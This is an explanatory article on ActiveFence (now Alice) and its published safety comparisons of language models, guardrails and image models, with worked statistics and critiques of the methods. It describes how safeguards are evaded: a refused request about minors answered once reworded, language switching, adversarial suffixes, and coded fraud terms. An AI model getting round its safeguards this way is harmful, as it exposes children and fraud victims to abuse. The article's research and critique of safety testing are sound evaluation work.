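# ActiveFence's published reports on safety failures of large language models

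## The company and how a model safety comparison is made

ActiveFence, which renamed itself Alice in January 2026, is a trust and safety company, meaning it helps online platforms find and remove abuse. Since 2023 it has published reports on generative AI, systems that produce text, images or sound on request. Two of the reports compare large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and answer written requests. For both, the company sent risky prompts to models from several developers and examined the answers. A risky prompt is a request written to see whether a model will give harmful content or mishandle a vulnerable user. The 2023 comparison covered six models and the 2025 one seven.

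### From platform abuse to AI models

Noam Schwartz, Iftach Orr, Alon Porat and Eyal Dykan founded ActiveFence in 2018. According to Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m*, its first systems helped social networks detect violent content, fraud, extremist propaganda, disinformation and coordinated activity. Its staff therefore had to track how abusers changed their methods to get round each new defence. In July 2021 the company announced $100 million in funding, at a valuation that the Israeli technology news site CTech put above $500 million.

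Generative AI created a second use for the same knowledge. Criminals used the new tools to mass-produce scams and phishing messages, while model developers needed a systematic way to find out how people could misuse their models. Globes dates the company's move into AI work to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Schwartz dates it slightly earlier in The Next Web's *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*, to work with the model developer Cohere in 2022, before ChatGPT reached the mainstream.

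On 18 May 2023 ActiveFence released a report on what its researchers had seen in hidden online communities. One observation in the announcement, Alice's *Generative AI Is the New Attack Vector for Platforms* (2023), resembles a model test. A major generative AI platform refused a request for a sexual story about two minors, but produced a sexualised story involving children after a few words were changed. ActiveFence also saw abusers switch languages to get round restrictions, and the comparison it presented three months later covered seven languages. Anecdotes like these prove that a safeguard can fail. A comparison of models is meant to show how often it fails and whether a rival's model does better.

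ActiveFence used the same announcement to launch services for AI developers, including automatic filters for prompts and outputs and red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary or misuser would. Alice now sells WonderBuild for adversarial testing before launch, WonderFence for filtering live traffic, and WonderCheck for repeat tests after launch, since a model's behaviour can change when its developer updates it. All three use Rabbit Hole, the company's collection of harmful content and attack patterns. SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026) traces the collection to records of fraud rings, extremist networks and manipulation campaigns that the company's analysts logged over the years. Alice now uses those records as the source of the test cases it sends to AI models.

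Schwartz argued for this approach in the renaming announcement, Alice's *The “Secret Sauce” Protecting the Internet is Now Securing AI* (2026): "You cannot secure a model with code alone". This is a sales pitch, but its core is plausible, because someone who has read thousands of real scam scripts will probably write more realistic test prompts than an engineer who has to imagine them. The company's Noam Bar gives a separate reason in *Why We Became Alice* (2026), arguing that the malicious content ActiveFence had spent years tracking became part of what AI models learned from. A weakness of the approach is that Rabbit Hole is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how closely its contents resemble what people type into chatbots. Deceiving a person on a social network is also a different activity from extracting a harmful answer from a model.

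The company changed its name to Alice on 14 January 2026, ten months after laying off 22 employees, about 7% of its workforce. It has since put the new name on some older pages, including at the start of the May 2023 announcement. On 25 August 2026 Alice announced a $140 million funding round led by the investment firm Apax Digital, bringing its total funding to $280 million. It gave no valuation, but The Next Web collected press figures ranging from $700 million to nearly $1 billion. By then the company had about 400 employees, more than 150 of them researchers in its AI security lab.

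### The publications

Five publications matter here, and their titles are easy to confuse:

- 18 May 2023: *Generative AI: The New Attack Vector for Platforms*, a threat report on how abusers use generative AI.
- By August 2023: *LLM Safety Review*, a comparison of six LLMs.
- By April 2025: *AI Model Safety: Emerging Threats Assessment*, a test of seven LLMs against 33 emerging threats.
- August 2025: *AI Security Benchmark Report*, a comparison of six systems that detect malicious prompts.
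- 25 November 2026: *ViSAFE Bench*, a test of 14 image generation models.

Two of the dates are the latest possible ones. The results of the first comparison existed by 23 August 2023, when the company held a webinar on them, according to the event page for Alice's *LLM Safety Review* (2023). The download page for the second comparison, ActiveFence's *AI Model Safety*, is undated.

Only the *LLM Safety Review* and the *Emerging Threats Assessment* compare language models. The figures in the May 2023 threat report describe abusers' behavior and don't measure which model is safer. ActiveFence counted a 172% increase in the volume of AI-generated child sexual abuse material shared in the first quarter of 2023, but did not give the underlying count in its announcement. It also cited a poll of almost 3,000 members of a closed forum, in which 78% had used generative AI for such material or planned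 to, and the remaining 22% "had plans to try the technology". Those two groups overlap as worded, so the split is hard to interpret.

The August 2025 benchmark tests guardrails, which are separate filters that check what goes into or comes out of a model. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) ranks six guardrails, including Alice's own, on how well they detect prompt injection, which is input that tries to override an AI system's instructions. These scores don't measure the LLM behind the filter. *ViSAFE Bench* deals with pictures, and a notice on Alice's blog describes it as a test with 1,510 adversarial prompts.

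### How a comparison works

A model comparison is a kind of benchmark, in which the tester applies the same fixed set of test items and scoring rules to several models. In red teaming, the tester changes approach when a model refuses and keeps going until something works. This helps testers find weaknesses, but it is a poor way to rank models because each model faces different questions. Testers can combine the two methods by turning red teamers' findings into a fixed list of prompts.

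Testers first choose the harm areas, or classes of harm, to test, such as child exploitation, hate speech, self-harm, misinformation or fraud. Some areas have much clearer right answers than others. For the safety index of dozens of models launched in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the testers included only harms that nearly everyone condemns. They left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response there is a matter of judgement. ActiveFence's 2023 review included hate speech and misinformation, where people often disagree about whether an answer is safe.

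The tester then writes prompts for each area. Some ask for harmful material outright and others disguise the request. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a collection of safety benchmarks from a research centre at Stanford University, includes both kinds. One prompt simply asks how to make a bomb. Others come from a benchmark called HarmBench, in which software adds a string of characters that makes no sense to a human reader but can get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A model will usually score worse on disguised prompts than on blunt ones in the same harm area.

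Next, the tester sends every prompt to every model and saves the responses. The tester has to decide whether "the model" includes the guardrails that many commercial services put around an LLM, which can block an answer that the LLM itself would have given. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own access points. It runs downloadable models on local machines without safety filters, because a motivated misuser could do the same. An LLM can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester who sends each prompt only once may record an unusually good or bad reply.

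People or another LLM then label each response safe or unsafe; HarmBench used both. A response is unsafe if it counts as harmful under the tester's labelling rules. Some replies to the bomb question are easy to label, since a refusal is safe and a reply that begins with a list of materials is unsafe. A reply that opens with a warning and then gives half the instructions is harder to label. It might be safe under one set of rules and unsafe under another, so a reader needs the rules as well as the scores.

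The last step is arithmetic. The unsafe rate is the share of all responses in the test that the labellers marked unsafe:

$$\text{unsafe rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe responses}}{\text{all responses}} \times 100\%$$

Suppose a tester sends 100 self-harm prompts and 100 fraud prompts to each of two invented models:

| | Unsafe responses, self-harm | Unsafe responses, fraud | Overall unsafe rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
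| Model A | 20 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 24 of 200 = 12% |
| Model B | 8 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 40 of 200 = 20% |

A company building a support service for teenagers would have good reason to prefer Model B, even though Model A looks safer, because Model B fails on only 8% of the self-harm prompts, compared with 20% for Model A.

The overall ranking also depends on the mix of prompts. If the tester had sent 150 self-harm prompts and 50 fraud prompts, and each model had failed at the same rate as before in each area, Model A would have given 32 unsafe responses (16%) and Model B 28 (14%). Model B would then rank as safer, although neither model had changed. So an overall unsafe rate is hard to interpret without the number of prompts in each harm area.

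The precision of a comparison also depends on the number of responses. Model A's 12% is based on 200 responses. If the prompts are a random sample from a larger pool, the usual 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way, so another model at 14% would be statistically indistinguishable from Model A.

### Who is asking, and when a refusal is wrong

Prompts involving the same harm can come from malicious or vulnerable users. Alice says *LLM Safety Review* examined prompts from both "bad actors and vulnerable users". The research consortium MLCommons makes a similar division in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024), which has test personas for typical, malicious and vulnerable users.

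In a common telephone scam, the caller pretends to work for a bank and tells the victim to move their savings to a "safe account". A malicious user might ask an LLM to write the caller's script. The good answer is to decline, perhaps with an offer to explain how people can recognise such calls. A vulnerable user might write, "My bank just rang and said I have to move my savings to a safe account within the hour. How do I raise my transfer limit?" Taken literally, this is a harmless question about online banking, but a model that simply answers it will help the victim lose the money. A flat refusal is little better, since the person still faces the scammer's deadline without help. The good answer says that the call sounds like fraud and tells the person to hang up and ring the number printed on their bank card.

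This complicates the labelling. A labeller can mark a refusal to the scriptwriter as safe. For the frightened customer, labellers need a rule on whether a bare refusal counts as safe, and the unsafe rate will depend on that rule. They also need to identify replies that contain no harmful words and are dangerous only because of who is reading them, which a tester who counts only refusals will miss.

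A model can also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. The unsafe rate does not measure this. An invented Model C that refused every request would have an unsafe rate of 0% on the scriptwriter's prompts but would be useless. To detect over-refusal, a tester has to add harmless prompts that look risky. Alice did this in its guardrail benchmark, where, as Johnston explains, some prompts contained alarming keywords but had an innocent purpose, such as a student's question about how a DDoS attack (flooding a website with traffic until it fails) works. A guardrail makes the corresponding mistake, called a false positive, when it blocks a harmless prompt.

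Artificial Analysis combines the two sides of the trade-off into a single score for LLMs. The score averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests of the same type that it answers, with more weight on refusals. How much more is a value judgement. Developers of a children's app might want refusals to count for most of the score, while fraud investigators would need a model that discusses scams in detail.

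## The 2023 comparison of six models

The press widely covered ActiveFence's May 2023 threat report but seems to have ignored the *LLM Safety Review*, a comparison of six LLMs that the company published three months later.

### The May threat report

For *Generative AI: The New Attack Vector for Platforms*, ActiveFence watched abusers and did not compare models. On the report's current download page, Alice's *GenAI*, the company contrasts this research with the industry's focus on "internal model safety". The report also contains a primer on generative AI and an overview of the rules on platforms' responsibility for AI-made content, according to *Generative AI new attack vector for trust safety*, an entry in the online library of the World Childhood Foundation, a child-protection charity.

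Several of the examples in ActiveFence's (2023) press release do not involve LLMs. One was a fake image of Vladimir Putin kneeling before Xi Jinping, which reached 10 million users. Another was a fake audio recording in which a well-known British reporter seemed to call for rebellion. The chatbot examples were a phishing email, a fake app review and the request that a major platform refused but answered after it was rephrased. ActiveFence did not name the platform or give the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the release.

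The release is dated 18 May 2023, but the report probably came out on 23 May. ActiveFence gives that date for the release on its news page, and Bloomberg News reported that the company published the report that day.

### Where the 172% comes from

The figure that travelled furthest was the 172% rise in shared AI-generated child sexual abuse material in the first quarter of 2023. The release contains no counts, but Bloomberg News' *Predators Exploit AI Tools to Depict Abuse, Prompting Warnings* (2023) has a pair that fits. Avi Jager, ActiveFence's head of child safety and human exploitation, told Bloomberg that users of one prominent forum had shared 68 sets of AI-generated images in the first four months of 2023. In the last four months of 2022, ActiveFence had seen 25 such posts there. The rise from 25 to 68 is

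$$\frac{68-25}{25} = 1.72 = 172\%$$

The match is exact, so the published figure almost certainly covers a single forum over two four-month periods. ActiveFence mentioned neither fact in the release, where the 172% reads like a measurement of the whole internet over one quarter.

The counts are also small. If each post were an independent event, the underlying rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 330%. The real uncertainty is larger because posts aren't independent, since one or two prolific users can write many of them. The counts are decent evidence that sharing increased on that forum, but weak evidence of how fast it grew elsewhere.

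Bloomberg also interviewed Yiota Souras, chief legal officer of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the US reporting line for such material. Souras said there had not yet been an overwhelming surge, but she expected a wave. Her organisation was then receiving about 80,000 reports a day of conventional abuse material.

Later counts were much larger. The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content* says that analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that gets such material taken down, found 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark web forum in a single month. They examined the 11,108 they considered potentially criminal. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that its staff assessed in 2025 as showing realistic abuse. These numbers aren't directly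 comparable with Jager's, because a "set" can hold any number of images and IWF applied its own criteria, but they suggest that he was right to tell Bloomberg the problem would get bigger.

### The forum poll

The other widely repeated figure came from a poll that administrators of a closed dark web forum ran among its members. ActiveFence found the poll but did not design it. In the release, the company divided respondents into 78% who had used generative AI for abuse material or planned to, and 22% who planned to try it.

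The two categories overlap, and they add up to 100%, which leaves nobody who declined. It would be surprising if none of almost 3,000 people had said no, even on a forum like this. An error in the company's summary of the answer options is more likely, but Alice's current copy of the release still has the same wording.

The number of respondents is also uncertain. The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse images pose new problems for investigators*, a summary of a Washington Post article, attributes to Jager a figure of about 80% from a survey of a forum with more than 3,000 participants. An article excerpt on Zeus News also gives 3,000 as the forum's membership. If 3,000 is the membership, the number who answered could be far lower, and members already interested in the technology were probably the most likely to vote. The poll shows that many people on one forum wanted to use these tools,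 but it can't support an estimate for offenders in general.

### Reporting and reprints

Some coverage of the May report added new information. Bloomberg obtained the forum counts, interviewed Souras, printed a response from the image-model developer Stability AI and itself found related material on another forum. In June, Harwell (2023) reported for the Washington Post, in *Generative AI complicates accountability for online child sexual exploitation*, that thousands of AI-generated images had appeared on such forums. ActiveFence's press page, *Media, News & Awards*, also lists Ars Technica and Rolling Stone articles on AI-generated abuse images.

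Other outlets repeated the company's text. Help Net Security's *Generative AI* closely rewrites the release and adds no reporting, and Vumetric's *Generative AI* (2023) is an aggregator's excerpt of that rewrite. The marketing site MarTech Series reprinted the release from Alice nearly word for word, crediting the distribution service PR Newswire. The 172% figure on all three sites is therefore a single claim from the company. None of the three included the counts from Bloomberg's article, which a reader needs to judge the figure.

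### What the LLM Safety Review tested

ActiveFence says its subject-matter experts ran over 20,000 prompts for the *LLM Safety Review* to analyse the responses of six leading LLMs in seven major languages. It billed the result as the first independent benchmark of LLM safety. On the current version of the page, Alice lists the four harm areas as child exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and misinformation.

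Testing in several languages made sense. Jager had told Bloomberg in May that text and image generators tended to have weaker filters outside English. If so, an English-only test would make a model look safer than it was for much of the world. A multilingual test could also show whether some developers had dealt with this weakness better than others.

The original registration page for the 23 August 2023 webinar by ActiveFence (now Alice) lists four speakers, all from the company: Inbal Goldberger, its vice president for trust and safety; Yoni Deblinger, its vice president for extremism; Guy Paltieli, a senior child safety researcher; and Nitzan Tamari, an adviser on generative AI safety. They would know what harmful material in their fields looks like, which is the main advantage a trust and safety company brings to a test like this.

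The public pages for the report and the webinar give the outline of the test and little else:

| | On the public pages |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts | More than 20,000, with no examples |
| Models | Six, with no names or versions |
| Languages | Seven, with no names |
| Harm areas | Child exploitation, hate speech, self-harm, misinformation |
| Testers | ActiveFence's subject-matter experts |
| Labelling | No rules, and no indication of whether people or software applied them |
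| Results | No unsafe rate for any model, language or harm area |

Alice says that the report compares the models' strengths and weaknesses, which implies that it gives results for each model. It may not name them, since testers sometimes publish such results under labels like "Model 1". The public description is unclear on this, and it would be a mistake to guess the six names from which chatbots were popular in the summer of 2023.

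It is also unclear what counted as a model. The company writes about LLMs on the report's page, but on the webinar page Alice says the review looked for gaps in the basic safety of "GenAI apps and LLM providers". If some of the six were apps with their own filters and others were bare models, the comparison would partly measure those filters, and a developer choosing an LLM to build on could misjudge how safe the underlying models are.

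The missing labelling rules matter most for self-harm, where the unsafe rate depends heavily on whether a bare refusal to a person in distress counts as safe. Readers cannot tell from the public pages which rule ActiveFence used. Misinformation has a similar problem, because a response can contain both a false claim and a statement that experts reject it.

### How far 20,000 prompts go

The test used 20,000 prompts to compare six models in seven languages and four harm areas. That makes 6 × 7 × 4 = 168 combinations, each covered by only a fraction of the prompts. How precise the results are for each combination depends on what the 20,000 figure counts.

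The 20,000 figure may be the total for the whole test. ActiveFence would then have collected about 20,000 answers, or about 119 for each of the 168 cells if they were split evenly. Alternatively, every model may have received all 20,000 prompts, spread over the languages and harm areas. Each model would then have 28 cells with about 714 answers in each, and the whole test would have produced 120,000 answers.

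The usual 95% margin of error for an unsafe rate $p$, written as a fraction, from $n$ answers is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

It is widest when half of the answers are unsafe. At that rate, the two readings give these margins:

| Unsafe rate for | 20,000 prompts in total | 20,000 prompts per model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model overall | 3,333 answers, ±1.7 points | 20,000 answers, ±0.7 points |
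| One model in one harm area | 833 answers, ±3.4 points | 5,000 answers, ±1.4 points |
| One model in one harm area and one language | 119 answers, ±9.0 points | 714 answers, ±3.7 points |

Either way, the test was large enough to give a fairly precise overall rate for each model. The readings come apart in the single cells, which matter to someone with a specific question, such as how a model handles self-harm prompts in one particular language. Suppose one model gave unsafe answers to 45% of those prompts and another to 55%. The margin on the difference between them is about 13 points with 119 answers each, so the gap could be chance. With 714 answers each it is about 5 points, and the gap would be real. (If both models answered identical prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison could narrow these margins somewhat.)

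ActiveFence's wording fits both readings. On the report's page, it writes "We ran over 20,000 prompts", which could be a count of everything the testers sent. In a list of its webinars, it says it tested the responses of six LLMs, in seven languages, "to over 20,000 prompts". This sounds more like one set sent to every model, which would mean the larger test, but it is promotional text rather than a description of method. It would also fit a third design, in which the testers translated each of the 20,000 prompts into all seven languages. That would mean 5,000 answers per cell and 840,000 in total, far more than a team of specialists could read. ActiveFence could settle the question by stating the number of responses.

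These margins are best cases because they assume an even split, which ActiveFence has not confirmed, and independent prompts. Testers often build a large set by making many variants of a smaller number of originals, and a model that fails on one variant will tend to fail on the others. If ActiveFence did this, the effective sample was smaller than the number of prompts. Even if every margin were correct, the intervals for about 8 of the 168 cells would miss the true rate by chance, so the most striking cell could easily be noise.

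A mistake in the labelling rules or an unrealistic set of prompts would bias every cell in the table in the same direction, and adding more prompts would not fix it. Readers would need to see the rules and some of the prompts to detect these errors.

### Reception

ActiveFence's press page lists no article or press release about the *LLM Safety Review*, and it shows no company announcements between 19 July and 7 September 2023. The page is selective, so it may omit some coverage. Still, it includes four articles on AI-generated abuse images, and ActiveFence would have had good reason to include one on its benchmark. The apparent lack of coverage may be because ActiveFence didn't announce the review, or because the only figure on the review's public pages was the size of the test, whereas the May release gave reporters a percentage to print.

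The six unnamed models date from August 2023 or earlier, and newer ones have long superseded them, so nobody choosing an LLM now could rely on their scores, even if ActiveFence published them all. The scores could still serve as a baseline if the company also released the models' names, the prompts and the labelling rules, because anyone could then run the same test on a current model and measure the change.

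## The 2025 test of seven models and the benchmarks that followed

In early 2025, ActiveFence tested how seven LLMs handle 33 "emerging threats", or types of abuse that had only recently appeared, for its *Emerging Threats Assessment*. The company's earlier comparison, the 2023 review, had covered familiar harm areas in seven languages.

ActiveFence was offering the report on its homepage by 3 April 2025. It may have come out a few weeks earlier, because ActiveFence also advertised it on an event page for Nvidia's GTC conference, which began on 18 March, though the company could have added the advertisement later. By August the ActiveFence homepage listed the report under another title, *Emerging Threats Risk Assessment: Are LLMs Ready?*

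On the download page, ActiveFence lists the subjects as child safety, fraud and abuse, and promises to reveal "critical gaps". The company's public pages do not name the seven models or the 33 threats, or give a prompt count, labelling rules or results for any model. ActiveFence disclosed more about the 2023 review, for which it gave the number of prompts.

### How a test of new abuse differs

Many safety tests use well-known harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Developers train their models to refuse these requests, so a good score may only show that the developer prepared for the test.

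To test a model against emerging threats, analysts spot a new abuse tactic on a forum, work out what an abuser would want from an LLM, and write prompts in the words abusers currently use. If fraudsters began to call stolen bank logins "concert tickets", for example, a model that refuses to advertise stolen logins might still write an advertisement for "tickets" that come with a £5,000 balance. A labeller who didn't know the code would mark that response safe, so testers need specialist knowledge both to write the prompts and to score the answers. ActiveFence advertises such knowledge in more than 20 abuse areas.

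*SSP-Bench* (2026) uses software to generate prompts from older red-teaming collections and from real AI incidents in the AIAAIC repository. The software is instructed to write short, direct requests without role-play or hypothetical framing. This separates a model's ability to recognise a type of harm from its ability to recognise a disguised request. ActiveFence has not said publicly which kind of prompt it used, so a high unsafe rate could reflect a weakness in either ability.

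The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built long tasks around romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft, with adversaries ranging from non-technical individuals to organised groups. A model can give a series of answers that each look harmless but together make up a scam, and a test with one message per conversation would miss this.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (2026), which also covers models from other developers, reports that all the models performed substantially worse under adversarial testing, despite strong results on standard benchmarks. A model could therefore have a high unsafe rate in ActiveFence's test and a low one elsewhere.

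The choice of threats may also have raised the failure rate, if ActiveFence's analysts favoured tactics that had already worked on some model. Choosing such tactics is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users see harmful answers. OpenAI gives the same caveat about tests of its GPT-Image-2.5 models, because it wrote the prompts to produce violations.

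### The 44% figure

The results in circulation come from OffSeq's *New research confirms what we suspected*, an entry of 17 December 2025 in a feed of cybersecurity threats. OffSeq labels the text as AI analysis, and its timestamps show that the software finished ten seconds after the entry entered the database. According to this summary:

- 44% of the models' outputs were risky.
- 68% of the unsafe outputs related to hate speech.
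- The models handled fraud comparatively well.
- No model was fully safe.

None of these findings appears on ActiveFence's public pages. The percentages are probably genuine, since summarising software usually copies numbers from its source. It is more likely to misstate what a number refers to than to invent the number.

The last finding is weaker than it sounds, because almost any model will fail a large adversarial test at least once. A model that gave unsafe answers to 1% of prompts would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 independent prompts without a failure. The fraud finding includes no figure, and it could mean that the models were good at recognising fraud or that ActiveFence's fraud prompts were easier than the others.

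The pooled 44% depends on the mix of prompts, as any overall unsafe rate does. Suppose the models have an unsafe rate of 60% in one harm area and 20% in another. With 100 prompts in each area, they would give 80 unsafe responses out of 200, or 40%. With 120 prompts in the first area and 80 in the second, the rate would be 44%, and with 150 and 50 it would be 50%. ActiveFence could have moved its headline figure several points in either direction by choosing a different mix, without any change in the models.

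The figure also combines results from seven models, so a company can't use it to choose between them. If each model received the same number of prompts, all seven could have had unsafe rates near 44%, or four could have been at 20% and three at 76%.

Readers cannot calculate a margin of error for ActiveFence's 44% because the company did not publish the underlying counts. In an audit of chatbots, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) reported that 145 of its 420 multi-turn attacks succeeded, which gives a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points if the attacks were independent.

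### Two readings of 68%

As OffSeq words it, the 68% is the share of unsafe outputs that involved hate speech. In every 1,000 outputs, 440 would be unsafe, and about 299 of those would involve hate speech. But the original figure may have been the share of answers to hate speech prompts that were unsafe, which software could easily turn into OffSeq's wording.

The two readings have different consequences, depending on how many of the 1,000 outputs were answers to hate speech prompts:

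| Answers to hate speech prompts | If 68% of unsafe outputs were hate speech | If 68% of hate speech answers were unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | Impossible: 299 unsafe answers from 250 | Hate speech 68%, other areas 36% |
| 500 | Hate speech 60%, other areas 28% | Hate speech 68%, other areas 20% |
| 800 | Hate speech 37%, other areas about 70% | Impossible: 544 unsafe answers, but only 440 in total |

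The first row matters most. OffSeq lists four areas: hate speech, disinformation, fraud and child safety. If ActiveFence split its prompts evenly between them, OffSeq's wording cannot be right and the 68% must be an unsafe rate. The wording can be right only if hate speech accounts for at least 30% of all outputs, which is possible if, for example, at least 10 of the 33 threats involved hate speech and each threat had the same number of prompts.

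Even if OffSeq's wording is correct, hate speech may not have been the models' worst area. In the last row, hate speech accounts for most of the unsafe outputs only because it makes up most of the test, and the models do much worse on everything else. The figure supports OffSeq's conclusion that the models handle hate speech poorly only if hate speech made up less than 68% of the test. That seems likely for a report on 33 varied threats, but ActiveFence would have to publish the test's breakdown to confirm it.

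### From a model test to a security alert

OffSeq's software picked up the report from Reddit's netsec forum, where someone had posted a link to a file hosted by the marketing software company HubSpot. The post had a score of zero, and the OffSeq entry had 52 views by the next morning. The software classified the post as newsworthy partly because it contained the word "exploit". It also labeled the research as recent, although the report was at least eight months old.

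OffSeq then rated the "threat" as high severity, citing the ease of misusing the models and a broad impact on confidentiality, the integrity of information and society. The confidentiality claim is hard to defend, since a chatbot that writes hate speech doesn't expose anyone's private data. OffSeq concedes that this is not a traditional software vulnerability, but the entry still follows the format of one and lists eight affected European countries. The software picked these for their AI adoption and strict regulation, and nothing in the entry suggests that ActiveFence tested anything there. The recommended remedies include content filters, "ideally leveraging external threat intelligence providers like ActiveFence", which repeats the vendor's sales message as security advice.

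ActiveFence's separate test of one Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, did reach a newspaper audience. Ynetnews' *DeepSeek AI model lacks protection mechanism, open to use by pedophiles* reports that 38% of the model's responses to dangerous prompts were harmful. The article describes DeepSeek as having "zero guardrails" and claims that any Western model would have refused the requests it lists. Compared with the 44% average for the seven leading LLMs, however, the 38% rate would make DeepSeek safer than average, which is nearly the opposite of the article's message. ActiveFence probably used different prompts in the two tests, so the rates should not be compared.

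These claims have become harder to check against the original report since the company changed its name. The report's address on the Alice site now leads to *AI Skills Security* by Sadek and Berger (2026), an unrelated guide to the risks of add-on instructions for AI agents.

### The guardrail benchmark

ActiveFence published its next comparison, a table of scores, in August 2025. Johnston gives results for six guardrails that were tested on detecting prompt injection, such as instructions hidden inside a story or a nested request. The test used more than 28,000 prompts in 13 languages.

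Recall is the share of attacks that a guardrail catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, so a guardrail needs both high precision and high recall to score well.

| Guardrail | F1 | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
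| ActiveFence (now Alice) | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.054 |
| ProtectAI | 0.643 | 0.580 | 0.723 | 0.275 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.621 | 0.793 | 0.511 | 0.070 |
| Bedrock | 0.561 | 0.712 | 0.463 | 0.098 |
| Deepset | 0.558 | 0.395 | 0.955 | 0.770 |
| Azure | 0.412 | 0.838 | 0.273 | 0.028 |

ActiveFence ranked its own product first on F1 and precision, and its homepage promoted the result under the word "Proven". Deepset caught more attacks than ActiveFence but flagged 77% of harmless prompts. Azure raised about half as many false alarms as ActiveFence but missed most of the attacks. On these prompts, ActiveFence's balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms looks the most useful.

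Precision has the same weakness as the pooled 44%, because it depends on the mix of prompts. If a fraction $a$ of the prompts are attacks and $F$ is the false positive rate,

$$P = \frac{aR}{aR + (1-a)F}$$

Every row of the table fits a value of $a$ of about 0.35, so the scores are consistent with each other and roughly a third of the test prompts were attacks. The share is probably far smaller on most real services. If attacks made up 1% of 10,000 prompts and the product kept the same recall and false positive rate, it would catch about 83 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 535 harmless prompts, so its precision would fall from 89% to 13%.

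Johnston also reports that ActiveFence scored highest in all 13 languages, but gives scores for only three of them (Chinese, Dutch and French) and omits Azure. The product's F1 in those three was between 0.78 and 0.79, somewhat below its overall score. Bedrock's F1 in Chinese was 0.011.

Other tests give different rankings or scores. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also ranked their own company's product first, ahead of three competitors, in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Deepset caught every attack in a set of emails with a precision of 0.64, well above the 0.395 in ActiveFence's test. Deepset flagged too much in both tests, but its exact precision depended on the data.

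The false positive rates also measure excessive caution, which the public pages for the two language-model tests don't mention. A missed attack doesn't necessarily cause harm, because the LLM behind the guardrail might still refuse.

### ViSAFE Bench

The company had meanwhile taken on work for developers of image models. Alice's *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026), a case study from October, describes how the company's specialists wrote hundreds of adversarial prompts for Black Forest Labs, the developer of the FLUX image models. They looked for weaknesses involving deepfakes, intimate images made without consent, and child safety.

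Seven weeks later, on 25 November 2026, Alice announced ViSAFE Bench, for which it tested 14 image models with 1,510 adversarial prompts. It judged half of the outputs unsafe and added that frequent refusals had concealed unsafe pictures. The second finding probably means that refusals can lower a model's unsafe rate across all prompts even when many of the images it does produce are unsafe. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 700 of 1,000 prompts and produces 300 images, 240 of them unsafe, has an unsafe rate of 24% per prompt but 80% per image. Another that refuses only 100 of the prompts and produces 900 images, 360 of them unsafe, looks worse per prompt, at 36%, but much better per image, at 40%.

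The rate per prompt shows how often an attacker succeeds, while the rate per image shows how often the model's images are unsafe when it doesn't refuse. It is unclear from Alice's announcement whether "outputs" includes refusals. If it covers only images, and the models refused 40% of the prompts, then 30% of the prompts produced unsafe images, not half.

*FVH-Bench* (2026) reports refusals separately from harm in the images. The eleven image models it tested refused 2.45% of requests on average, far below the high refusal rates in Alice's test. Much of the difference is probably due to the prompts, since *FVH-Bench* covers images that are not overtly harmful but would help someone carry out a misuse.

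ViSAFE Bench covers harmful images, which the two language-model tests could not measure. Labellers have to judge what a picture shows, including whether it sexualises a real person or a child, and a model can produce such a picture from a prompt with no explicit words. Alice's announcement does not name the 14 models, so it is unclear whether the company was evaluating a client's model.

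## How the reports compare with independent safety evaluations

ActiveFence disclosed less about its two model comparisons than several outside testers disclosed about theirs. Some other evaluators also disclosed little. In 2024, Stanford CRFM complained that outside safety evaluations were often opaque in both process and results. Among other examples, it cited the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that had reported results for five models without naming them.

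### What other testers publish

Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, sent 100 English prompts to 15 LLMs. They hand-wrote 20 prompts for each of five harm areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. The requests are blunt, and almost any chatbot should refuse them. Each model answered the set twice, once with no standing instructions and once with a short instruction to avoid harmful content, for 3,000 answers in total. Three trained annotators labelled every answer under written guidelines. All three agreed on 92% of the answers, and the majority decided the rest.

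Overall, 20% of the answers were unsafe. Without the safety instruction, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 to 69% for Dolly v2, and the instruction cut the average from 25% to 16%. These models are long obsolete, but anyone can still download the prompts and run them on newer models. The main weakness is the small number of prompts. One unsafe answer changes a model's score in a harm area by five percentage points, and a model that answers all 100 prompts safely could still have a true unsafe rate of about 3%, if the prompts are a random sample of such requests.

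AILuminate is far larger. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AILUMINATE* as an industry standard from MLCommons, with 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, privacy and unqualified professional advice. Half of the prompts are a practice set for developers, and the other half are confidential and determine the grades. MLCommons has put 1,200 of the practice prompts online, or 5% of the total. A panel of AI models labels the answers, and people check a small sample. The labelling rules are public and quite specific. For example, a model may write a scene in which one bank robber encourages another, but may not itself encourage a robbery.

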